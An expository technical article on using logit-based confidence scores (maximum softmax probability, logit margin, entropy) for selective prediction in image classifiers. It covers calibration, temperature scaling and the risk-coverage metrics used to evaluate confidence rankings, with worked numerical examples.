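# Logit-based confidence as a baseline for selective prediction in image classifiers

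## How a classifier's logits become a decision to accept or reject

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand object categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection used in much of this research. Some of its labels will be wrong. In a hospital or a car, it helps to know which labels are doubtful so that a doctor or driver can take over those cases. In selective prediction, the classifier therefore answers only when a confidence score reaches some cut-off.

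The confidence score that takes the least extra computation is one derived from the logits, which the network already produces to choose a label. This makes it the usual baseline for more elaborate methods. People may want the score to be accurate as a probability, so that about 80 of 100 predictions with 80% confidence are correct, or they may only want it to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue that the usual kind of fix for the probabilities does little to improve the ranking, though they note that many people expect it to.

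### From picture to label

An image classifier's last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. For example, a network with three classes might respond to a photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Logits have no unit or fixed range, can be negative, and need not add up to any particular total. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, here cat.

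To turn logits into something that looks like a set of probabilities, the softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For K classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the softmax value of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For the cat photograph, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by this sum gives softmax values of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which some papers call the softmax response. The system accepts "cat" if the cut-off is 0.80, but if the cut-off is 0.90 it withholds the label and passes the photograph on.

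The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 104, 102 and 101 give the same three values as logits of 4, 2 and 1. Its exponential turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average MSP was 91%. The softmax divides all of the probability among the listed classes, so it can't assign any to the possibility that an image shows none of them.

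### Other scores from the same logits

MSP is the most common confidence score. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) collects the formulas for it and the alternatives. The maximum logit score is the largest logit, taken before softmax. The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest. Negative entropy is the sum of $p_k \log p_k$ over all classes; it is zero when one class has all the probability and falls to $-\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For all of these scores, a higher value means more confidence.

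The scores can disagree. For example, a second photograph, of a dog, might give logits of 6 for dog and 3.8 each for cat and fox.

| Score | Formula | Cat photograph (4, 2, 1) | Dog photograph (6, 3.8, 3.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 4 | 6 |
| Logit margin | largest $z_k$ minus second largest | 2 | 2.2 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | −0.52 | −0.60 |

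MSP and negative entropy rank the cat photograph higher for confidence, while the maximum logit and the logit margin rank the dog photograph higher. In the dog photograph, two other classes have logits close to the dog's. The softmax spreads probability over both, but the margin uses only the larger of the two, and the maximum logit uses neither. The predicted labels are the same under all four scores, but the choice of score determines which photograph the system rejects first.

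The rows also differ in kind. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, point out that a score must lie between 0 and 1 to be assessed as a probability, but any real number can be used to rank predictions. A margin of 2.2 can therefore be used to set a cut-off, even though it isn't an estimate of how often the classifier is correct.

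### Calibration

MSP does look like such a claim, and calibration is the property of living up to it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No real classifier meets this exactly. Nor could a finite test set confirm that one did, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images share the same value.

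So in practice researchers put predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the share of images in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of images in bin m, and n is the total number of images. For example, 100 test images might fall into two bins. The upper bin has 60 images with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 54 of the predictions are right, a gap of 0.05. The lower bin has 40 images with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 24 are right, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 7%. Guo and colleagues, and later Galil and colleagues, used 15 bins of equal width. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

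Guo and colleagues found that the networks they tested mostly had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%, and were typically overconfident. The highest ECE for an image classifier in their table was 16.5%, for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 100 classes). LeNet, a much older and smaller network, had an ECE of 4.9% on the same pictures but misclassified more of them.

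Guo and colleagues' explanation starts with the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which for each image is minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the true class. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by increasing the winning logits' lead over the others. On new images, accuracy does not rise enough to match the extra confidence. In one CIFAR-100 run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the negative log-likelihood got worse because the network's probabilities were becoming less reliable. Guo and colleagues do not claim causation here, but they found that ECE grew with depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

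### Temperature scaling

If the logits are too far apart, temperature scaling can shrink them. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax, and leaves the network unchanged. T = 1 has no effect. A larger T moves the softmax values closer together, and each approaches 1/K as T grows, where K is the number of classes. A T below 1 spreads them further apart.

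At T = 2, the cat photograph's logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its softmax values become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the MSP drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The prediction is still cat, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. Temperature scaling therefore never changes a classifier's accuracy, but it can change which photographs the system accepts at a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.70, the system accepts this photograph when T = 1 and rejects it when T = 2.

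Guo and colleagues fit T on held-out images, meaning labelled images that played no part in training the network. They pick the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood there:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, p_{y_i}(\mathbf{z}_i / T)$$

where $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the logit vector of held-out image i, $y_i$ its true class, and $p_{y_i}(\mathbf{z}_i/T)$ the softmax value of that class after division by T. This is the same loss that drives training, with a single adjustable number in place of millions.

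To illustrate the trade-off, suppose ten held-out photographs all have logits (4, 2, 1) for cat, dog and fox, and that six show cats and four show dogs. Raising T from 1 to 2 adds about 0.29 to the loss on each cat photograph, because the correct class loses probability. It subtracts about 0.71 from the loss on each dog photograph, which the network had confidently misclassified as a cat. The total loss falls from 9.7 to 8.6. The loss is lowest at T ≈ 1.78, where the MSP is 0.66. This is much closer to the true 60% than the MSP of 0.84 at T = 1, but it doesn't match exactly because the same T applies to all three classes, and raising it also increases the probability of fox, which is never the correct class.

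The procedure is fast because the search is a one-dimensional convex problem. Guo and colleagues report that it takes about ten iterations, a fraction of a second. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of ResNet-152, a large network trained on ImageNet, from 5.5% to 1.9%.

More flexible methods did no better overall than temperature scaling, and matrix scaling did far worse. It fits a full linear transformation of the logits, which has too many parameters for a held-out set of a few thousand images. It left the 110-layer network with an ECE of 25.5%, worse than with no correction, and failed to converge on ImageNet. Temperature scaling was usually the best method or close to it, though the paper's table has exceptions to the claim in its text that temperature scaling beats every rival on images. On photographs of cars, for example, replacing each confidence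 with the accuracy of its bin gave an ECE of 1.7%, against 2.4% for temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images come from the same source as the images met in use. A T that suits sharp daylight photographs may not suit blurred ones. Changing T preserves the ranking of classes within one image, but it can change how images rank against each other under MSP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still recommends temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training, and adds that it preserves the ranking of predictions, which is true only of classes within an image.

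The phrase "logit calibration" can hide this distinction because people use it in two senses. Strictly, it means rescaling logits so that the resulting probabilities match accuracy, and temperature scaling is the standard method. More loosely, it means using any score derived from the logits as the confidence baseline, with or without rescaling. A report that "calibrated logits" caught most of a classifier's errors could mean either. Below, "calibration" refers only to the rescaling, and "logit-based score" refers to any score derived from the logits, including MSP and the logit margin.

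### The cut-off, coverage and selective risk

Given a score, the decision rule is short. Write κ(x) for the confidence in the prediction on image x and θ for the cut-off. The system accepts the prediction if κ(x) ≥ θ and otherwise returns no label. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result with two quantities. Let g(x) be 1 for an accepted image and 0 for a withheld one, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

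$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Coverage is the share of images the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those images. If a system accepts 800 of 1,000 images and mislabels 16 of those 800, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. Selective risk excludes errors on the 200 rejected images, which someone still has to handle.

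Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers risk. Galil and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The network misclassifies about 5% of the images when it answers on all of them. When it withholds answers on the 20% of images with the lowest MSP, which include nearly all of its mistakes, the error rate on the rest is about 0.5%.

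The right balance between risk and coverage depends on the application. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. A hospital that can tolerate at most 1% errors fixes the risk at that level and maximizes coverage. A hospital whose specialists can review at most a tenth of the scans fixes coverage at 90% and minimizes risk. Both may use the same confidence score and differ only in how they set θ. Estimating θ from a limited sample introduces error, so measuring the risk on a test set does not by itself guarantee it.

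Neither quantity depends on whether the score is accurate as a probability. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for selection because no cut-off can separate one prediction from another. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it assigns 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 40%, because confidence differs from accuracy by 40 percentage points in both groups (60% against 100% for the correct predictions, and 40% against 0% for the wrong ones). Yet a cut-off of 0.5 gives 40% coverage with no errors.

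Real networks fall somewhere between the two. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 80%, so the MSP was a poor estimate of the probability of being correct. On the same images, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. The figure was 97% for handwritten digits and 87% for CIFAR-100, so the separation weakened as the task got harder. They concluded that softmax values are misleading when read as probabilities but still separate correct predictions from wrong ones well.

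### Why people start with this baseline

Logit-based scores are attractive mainly because they require little extra work. The network already computes its logits to produce a label, so a score adds only a few arithmetic operations. There is no need to retrain the network, build a second model, or run the image through again. Fitting T and choosing a cut-off takes only a held-out set of labelled images, and the method works on a network downloaded from a public repository as well as on one trained in-house. If a service returns softmax values but hides the logits, three of the four scores in the table can still be computed, all but the maximum logit, because the logarithms of the softmax values differ from the logits only by a constant for each image.

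The alternatives to logit-based confidence all require extra training or computation. Some methods change the architecture or the training objective so that the network learns when to abstain, which means retraining it. Others train a separate model on the network's internal features to predict its mistakes. Ensembles combine several networks, so computation grows with the number of networks. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that uses fewer resources. It runs one network many times on the same image, switching off a random part of it each time, and uses the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty.

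Geifman and El-Yaniv compared Monte Carlo dropout with MSP. The two gave nearly identical results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, about 10% of accepted predictions were wrong with MSP and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout, which also took many times the computation. They tested only one family of networks, with dropout only in the last fully connected layer, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better in general. It does explain why methods that need more computation were expected to show that they outperform MSP.

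### Where the baseline came from

The idea of a recognition machine that can decline to answer comes from work on reading printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) used statistical decision theory to handle worn print and electrical noise. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. He also considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is now called the fixed-coverage problem. Later writers tend to cite his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections instead. For example, *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model, although Chow had already used the weights in 1957.

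Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. MSP with a cut-off is the same rule, with softmax values in place of the true probabilities. The rule is optimal when the probabilities it uses are correct, but Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that it is no longer optimal when they contain errors.

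Cattelan and Silva trace the first real-world use of the logit margin to the zip-code reader that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, in the 1990 NIPS proceedings. This is a little generous, because the margin was only one of three conditions the reader applied together. The most active output unit had to exceed one threshold, the runner-up had to stay below another, and the difference between them had to exceed a third. The outputs were also not logits in the modern sense, as the network had no softmax and was trained to output +1 for the right digit and −1 for the rest.

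On a test set of 2,007 handwritten and 700 printed digits, Le Cun and colleagues' network had an error rate of 3.4%, and rejecting 5.7% of the digits reduced it to 1%. Reaching 1% on the handwritten digits alone required rejecting 9%. They report setting the thresholds on the test set itself, so these figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. De Stefano and Tortorella (1995), in *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons*, set the rejection threshold after training, using statistics on the network's behavior, and tested the method on about 300,000 characters.

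Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a cut-off on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as already folklore by the time deep networks arrived. Researchers began to measure it properly in 2016 and 2017. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as the common baseline and tested it on images, text and speech. Geifman and El-Yaniv related it to coverage and selective risk, and noted that a score for this purpose must rank predictions coherently but need not give absolute probabilities. They also said they knew of no rigorous explanation for why MSP ranks as well as it does. In 2017, Guo and colleagues worked on correcting the probabilities. They judged their corrections by calibration error, likelihood and accuracy, none of which directly measures whether correct predictions score higher than wrong ones.

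## How a confidence ranking is scored

Researchers start with a risk-coverage curve to check whether a confidence score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence cut-off changes. Galil and colleagues trace it to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

### A curve from ten predictions

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and we sort its predictions from most to least confident. Only the fifth and ninth are wrong. As we lower the confidence cut-off, we accept one more prediction at a time.

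| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% to 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 0.200 |

As coverage increases, the risk rises when an error is added and then falls as correct predictions are added, so rejecting more images does not always lower the risk. Here the risk is lower at 80% coverage than at 50%. At full coverage it equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. The table omits the confidence values because only their order matters.

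The area under the curve, AURC, is the mean of the selective risks at all N cut-offs:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate among the k most confident predictions. The ten risks add up to 1.057, so the AURC is about 0.106. Lower is better.

Papers calculate and scale AURC differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines, measures the area underneath, and divides it by the width of the coverage range, which starts at 1/N rather than zero. For the ten photographs, the area is 0.096 before division and 0.106 after. Some papers also multiply AURC by 100 or 1,000.

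### Separating the ranking from the error rate

An AURC of 0.106 is hard to interpret on its own. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out, a model with many errors has a high AURC even if its confidence score perfectly separates correct predictions from errors. The best order for the ten photographs puts the two errors last. The selective risk is then zero up to 80% coverage, 1/9 at 90% and 2/10 at 100%, which gives an AURC of 0.031. A random order gives 0.2 on average, which is the error rate.

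Excess AURC, or E-AURC, is the actual AURC minus the perfect-order AURC. In the example, it is 0.075. Rabanser and Papernot get the same quantity by averaging, over all coverages, how far accuracy falls short of what a perfect order would achieve. Here the shortfall is 20 percentage points at 50% coverage, 11 at 90%, and zero at 100%, where the order makes no difference.

Cattelan and Silva go a step further and divide by the distance between a random order and a perfect one:

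$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{error rate} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

For the ten photographs, this is 0.075 / 0.169, or about 0.44, so the ranking removes a little over half of the area that a perfect ranking would remove.

### Measures that count pairs, errors or coverage

Failure AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong prediction, in which the correct prediction has the higher confidence. Eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. The error at rank 5 has four correct predictions above it and the error at rank 9 has seven, so 11 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, which gives a score of 0.69. A random order scores 0.5 on average and a perfect order scores 1. Galil and colleagues note that psychologists have long used a rescaled version to study how well people judge their own answers. Human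 results mostly fall between 0.6 and 0.75.

Coverage at a required accuracy is the largest share of images the system can label while meeting that accuracy. The system can label four of the ten photographs if 90% of accepted labels must be right, and eight if the requirement is 85%.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the newest of these measures, the Area under the Generalized Risk Coverage curve (AUGRC). Unlike selective risk, generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of images, including the rejected ones. It is therefore the probability that an incoming image is both misclassified and accepted. For the ten photographs, generalized risk is 0 at the first four cut-offs, 0.1 at the next four, and 0.2 at the last two, so the AUGRC is 0.08.

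With a for accuracy, Traub and colleagues show that

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the failure AUROC. The second term is the value for a perfect order, and the first is the penalty for getting pairs wrong. The formula gives 0.07 for the ten photographs, slightly less than the direct count. The difference is the error rate divided by 2N, which vanishes on a large test set.

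### Which of two models can be filtered?

Two hypothetical share-price models from Galil and colleagues show how much these measures can differ when applied to the same pair. Model A is 95% accurate but always reports a confidence of 0.95, so its confidence cannot be used to filter out errors. This is possible with Model B, which is only 40% accurate but reports 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. The entries below for AUGRC, NAURC and Model A's excess AURC follow from the definitions above; the rest, except Model B's AURC, come from Galil and colleagues.

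| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.18 | A |
| Excess AURC | 0.049 | 0 | B |
| NAURC | 1 | 0 | B |
| Failure AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 0% | 40% | B |

Galil and colleagues report an AURC of 0.12 for Model B, but a perfect ranking at 40% accuracy gives about 0.23. Model A has the better AURC with either value.

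Replacing Model B's confidence values of 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would make it perfectly calibrated without changing which predictions it accepts. No such replacement could separate Model A's correct predictions from its mistakes, because all of its predictions share one value. Model A still scores better on AURC and AUGRC because its overall error rate is 5%, compared with 60% for Model B. An investor who can tolerate one bad trade in twenty might well prefer Model A.

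Model A also shows that AURC can depend on how ties are ordered. *ShiftGuard* (2026) scores tied predictions by their expected risk under a random order, which gives Model A an AURC of 0.05. Leaving ties in the order of the data file could give it an AURC of about 0.001 if the correct predictions came first.

### The dispute over measures

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, argue for using AURC instead of failure AUROC. They took a 100-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and turned its least confident correct predictions into errors, leaving the confidence values unchanged. The altered network can't be better than the original at any confidence cut-off. After 300 changes among 10,000 images, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, yet failure AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. AURC worsened, as it should, from 0.438 to 0.605 (apparently in per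 cent).

The same thing happens with the ten photographs. If the correct predictions at ranks 6, 7, 8 and 10 become errors, failure AUROC rises from 0.69 to a perfect 1, while accuracy falls from 80% to 40% and AURC worsens from 0.106 to 0.26.

Galil and colleagues reply that the experiment is artificial, since a real network that changed its label would probably change its confidence too. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and failure AUROC was 0.03, so in practice inaccurate models did not tend to score higher. They also argue that a network altered until its failure AUROC reached 1 would be valuable, because its confidence would perfectly separate correct predictions from wrong ones. This second argument is weak, because the original network is just as free of errors at the same cut-off. In the ten-photograph case, the top four predictions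 are correct both before and after the change.

Their better reason for using failure AUROC is that the models they compared differed widely in accuracy. AURC can improve either because the classifier makes fewer mistakes or because the score ranks its predictions better, and someone designing a confidence score needs to know which.

Excess AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, although it was meant to. Galil and colleagues compare two models that give every prediction the same confidence, one with 20% accuracy and the other with 80%. Neither model can rank its predictions, and NAURC is 1 for both, but their excess AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18.

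Cattelan and Silva have another reason to prefer NAURC to failure AUROC. People often tune a confidence score for whichever measure they report, and improving failure AUROC does not always improve AURC, so a score tuned for failure AUROC may be the wrong one for selective prediction. For any one classifier, NAURC always ranks competing scores in the same order as AURC.

Ding and colleagues proved that the two approaches partially agree. The failure AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. If two models are equally accurate and one has the better ROC curve throughout, it also has the better risk-coverage curve throughout, and the reverse is also true. The theorem does not cover curves that cross. In that case, the areas under the two types of curve can rank the models differently even when the models are equally accurate.

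Traub and colleagues object to AURC itself, and to NAURC with it, because of the weight it puts on confident errors. An error at rank t raises the selective risk at every cut-off from t onwards, and raises it most where few predictions have been accepted. Its contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

On a test set of 10,000 images, AURC gives an error on the most confident prediction about 14 times as much weight as an error in the middle of the ranking. AUGRC gives it twice as much. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the formula for the AURC weight with unlimited data, where the weight grows without bound towards the top of the ranking.

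Three more lists of ten predictions show the effect.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The last list has more errors than the first and a worse failure AUROC, but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10. Deep Gamblers, a method that learns a confidence score during training, had higher accuracy and a better failure AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout with entropy as the confidence score, but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors, out of 446, caused this reversal. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes.

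In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores ranked in the top three on five of the datasets. Each measure's ranking stayed stable when the test images were resampled, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes.

Still, whether AURC overweights confident errors depends on how people will use the system. If a hospital accepts only the tenth of its scans with the highest confidence, a mistake at the top of the ranking is serious, and AURC penalizes it heavily. Generalized risk is always small at such low coverage because the system accepts so few images. AUGRC also combines accuracy with ranking, as the two share-price models showed. Traub and colleagues intend this, arguing that a system can avoid undetected errors either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them.

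When two models' risk-coverage curves cross, a single number can't show which model is better at each coverage. Galil and colleagues compare EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, with ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer. The convolutional network has better accuracy and a better AURC, but its accepted predictions never exceed 95% accuracy, while the transformer's do at every coverage below 50%. Choosing by AURC would therefore give the wrong model to anyone who needs that accuracy. Galil and colleagues recommend comparing coverage at the required accuracy when that requirement is known, or averaging selective risk over only the coverages that matter. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest using a partial AUGRC when some coverages are irrelevant.

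Much of the disagreement is really about which question to ask.

| Measure | Question it answers | Ten photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | How often are accepted predictions wrong, averaged over all coverages? | 0.106 |
| Excess AURC | How much of that risk would a perfect order remove? | 0.075 |
| NAURC | Where does the order fall between perfect (0) and random (1)? | 0.44 |
| Failure AUROC | How often does a correct prediction outrank a wrong one? | 0.69 |
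| AUGRC | How often does an incoming image get a wrong label that is accepted, averaged over cut-offs? | 0.08 |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | How many images can the system answer on and still meet the target? | 40% |

All the values in the table are also calculated as if every error were equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC and excess AURC, even if the errors differ in severity. The same holds for image classifiers, so mistaking a fox for a dog counts as much as missing a tumour. AURC and AUGRC can be adapted by scoring each error by its severity instead of using 0 or 1, but failure AUROC only works with predictions that are simply right or wrong.

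## What the mathematics says about calibration and ranking

The theoretical case for MSP starts from an ideal classifier whose softmax values equal the true probability of every class for every image. For such a classifier, a prediction with MSP p has a chance of exactly 1 − p of being wrong. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs ε, accepting is the cheaper choice whenever 1 − p is at most ε, so the system should accept when

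$$\text{MSP}(x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

This is Chow's rule, and it is also optimal when nobody can assign a cost to a rejection. Suppose a system accepts an image whose label has a 70% chance of being right and rejects another, equally common, whose label has a 90% chance. Swapping the two leaves coverage unchanged and removes 0.2 expected errors. No such swap can improve a system that accepts images in order of MSP, highest first. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the full proof that the same rule is optimal for a stated rejection cost, a limit on selective risk, or a minimum coverage. The three cases differ only in the cut-off and in how the system treats images that fall exactly on it.

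The result applies to 0/1 loss, which counts all errors equally. If some errors are worse than others, the system should rank predictions by expected loss, which also depends on the probabilities of the classes it didn't predict.

The rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. To work at every cut-off, a score only has to rank images by their true probability of being classified correctly. The squares of those probabilities, for example, would be badly calibrated but would still rank the images optimally.

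### Calibration is a weaker condition

A classifier that outputs exact class probabilities is calibrated, but the reverse isn't true, because calibration only constrains the average accuracy at each confidence level. Accuracy can still differ widely between groups of images at the same level, as in this invented set of 300 images.

| Images | True chance that the label is right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
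| 100 clear | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 100 hard | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 100 middling | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Suppose the images are split equally into clear, middling and hard, and a classifier labels 100%, 70% and 60% of them correctly. It assigns a confidence of 0.80 to the clear and hard images and 0.70 to the middling ones. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the labels at 0.80 are right on average and 70% of those at 0.70. But it ranks the hard images above the middling ones and level with the clear ones. At a coverage of one third, the system accepts a random half of the clear and hard images and is right 80% of the time on average, whereas ranking by the true chance of being right would give 100%. At a coverage of two thirds, ranking by confidence gives 80% and ranking by true chance gives 85%.

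Calibration guarantees that a group with higher confidence has higher average accuracy. Ranking individual images correctly would also require calibration within finer groups. If confidence had to match accuracy separately for the clear images and the hard images, their shared confidence of 0.80 would become 1.00 for the clear images and 0.60 for the hard ones. Rabanser and Papernot discuss this stronger requirement, known as multicalibration, which is calibration across many subgroups defined by the image or by the network's internal features.

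### Rescaling a single score

Some calibration methods apply a function φ to the final confidence value κ(x). If φ is strictly increasing, then κ(x) ≥ θ exactly when φ(κ(x)) ≥ φ(θ). The system can therefore still accept every set of images it could accept before, with the cut-off moved from θ to φ(θ). The risk-coverage curve stays the same, and so do AURC, NAURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC, even if ECE falls from 20% to nearly zero.

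The argument fails if φ has flat stretches, because images with different scores then become tied. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, creates ties by design. Take the ten photographs from the previous section, with errors at ranks 5 and 9, and divide them into a top five and a bottom five. Each bin contains one error, so all ten photographs get a confidence of 0.8. The ECE on these photographs is now zero, but the confidences no longer rank them. With ties broken at random, the expected AURC rises from 0.106 to 0.2, the value for a random ranking. Binning can even reverse the order of two bins if the lower one has the higher accuracy.

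Isotonic regression avoids such reversals by fitting the best non-decreasing step function. On the ten photographs, it gives the top four a confidence of 1, the next four 0.75 and the last two 0.5. The expected AURC falls to 0.073 because isotonic regression merges the neighbours whose labels contradict the original order, and here it was fitted to the labels of the same photographs we are scoring it on. Among new photographs, those on the same step lose any useful order the original score gave them.

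A calibration map preserves the order of the scores, and so leaves the accepted set unchanged, only where it is strictly increasing. Rabanser and Papernot class both isotonic regression and histogram binning as order-preserving, though they later warn that binning destroys the order within each bin. With isotonic regression, this is easy to fix by reporting the calibrated value and breaking ties with the original score.

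### Why temperature scaling can reorder images

Temperature scaling doesn't act on the finished score. It changes the logits first, and the softmax then combines them. Let $d_j$ be the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the largest exponential gives

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + S(T)}, \qquad S(T) = \sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}$$

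where the sum runs over every class except the predicted one. A smaller S(T) means a higher MSP.

With two classes there is only one gap, d, so the MSP is $1/(1 + e^{-d/T})$. This increases with d at every temperature T, so images always rank in order of d. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a proof of the same result, in work on classifiers that return a set of plausible labels.

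With three or more classes, S(T) is a sum of several terms that grow at different rates as T rises. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two images with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3).

| | Gaps | S(1) | MSP at T = 1 | S(3) | MSP at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 and 1 | 0.736 | 0.576 | 1.433 | 0.411 |
| Second image | 0.1 and 3 | 0.955 | 0.512 | 1.335 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, the second image has the lower confidence because its runner-up logit is almost equal to its top logit. The runner-up's term is already 0.905 and can't rise above 1, so raising the temperature adds little to it. Both terms of the first image start at 0.368 and nearly double by T = 3. The two confidence curves cross at T ≈ 1.72, and above that temperature the system would accept the second image first.

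The general pattern follows from writing $r_j = e^{-d_j}$, so that S(T) is the sum of $r_j^{1/T}$. For T above 1, the power 1/T is concave, so for a fixed sum of the $r_j$, S(T) is larger when they are equal. If two images have the same MSP at T = 1, raising T therefore favours the one whose losing classes are more uneven. *The Open-World Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for OOD Intent Classification* (2022), a paper on sorting users' requests by purpose, uses a theorem of this kind to explain why raising T helps to separate familiar requests from unfamiliar ones.

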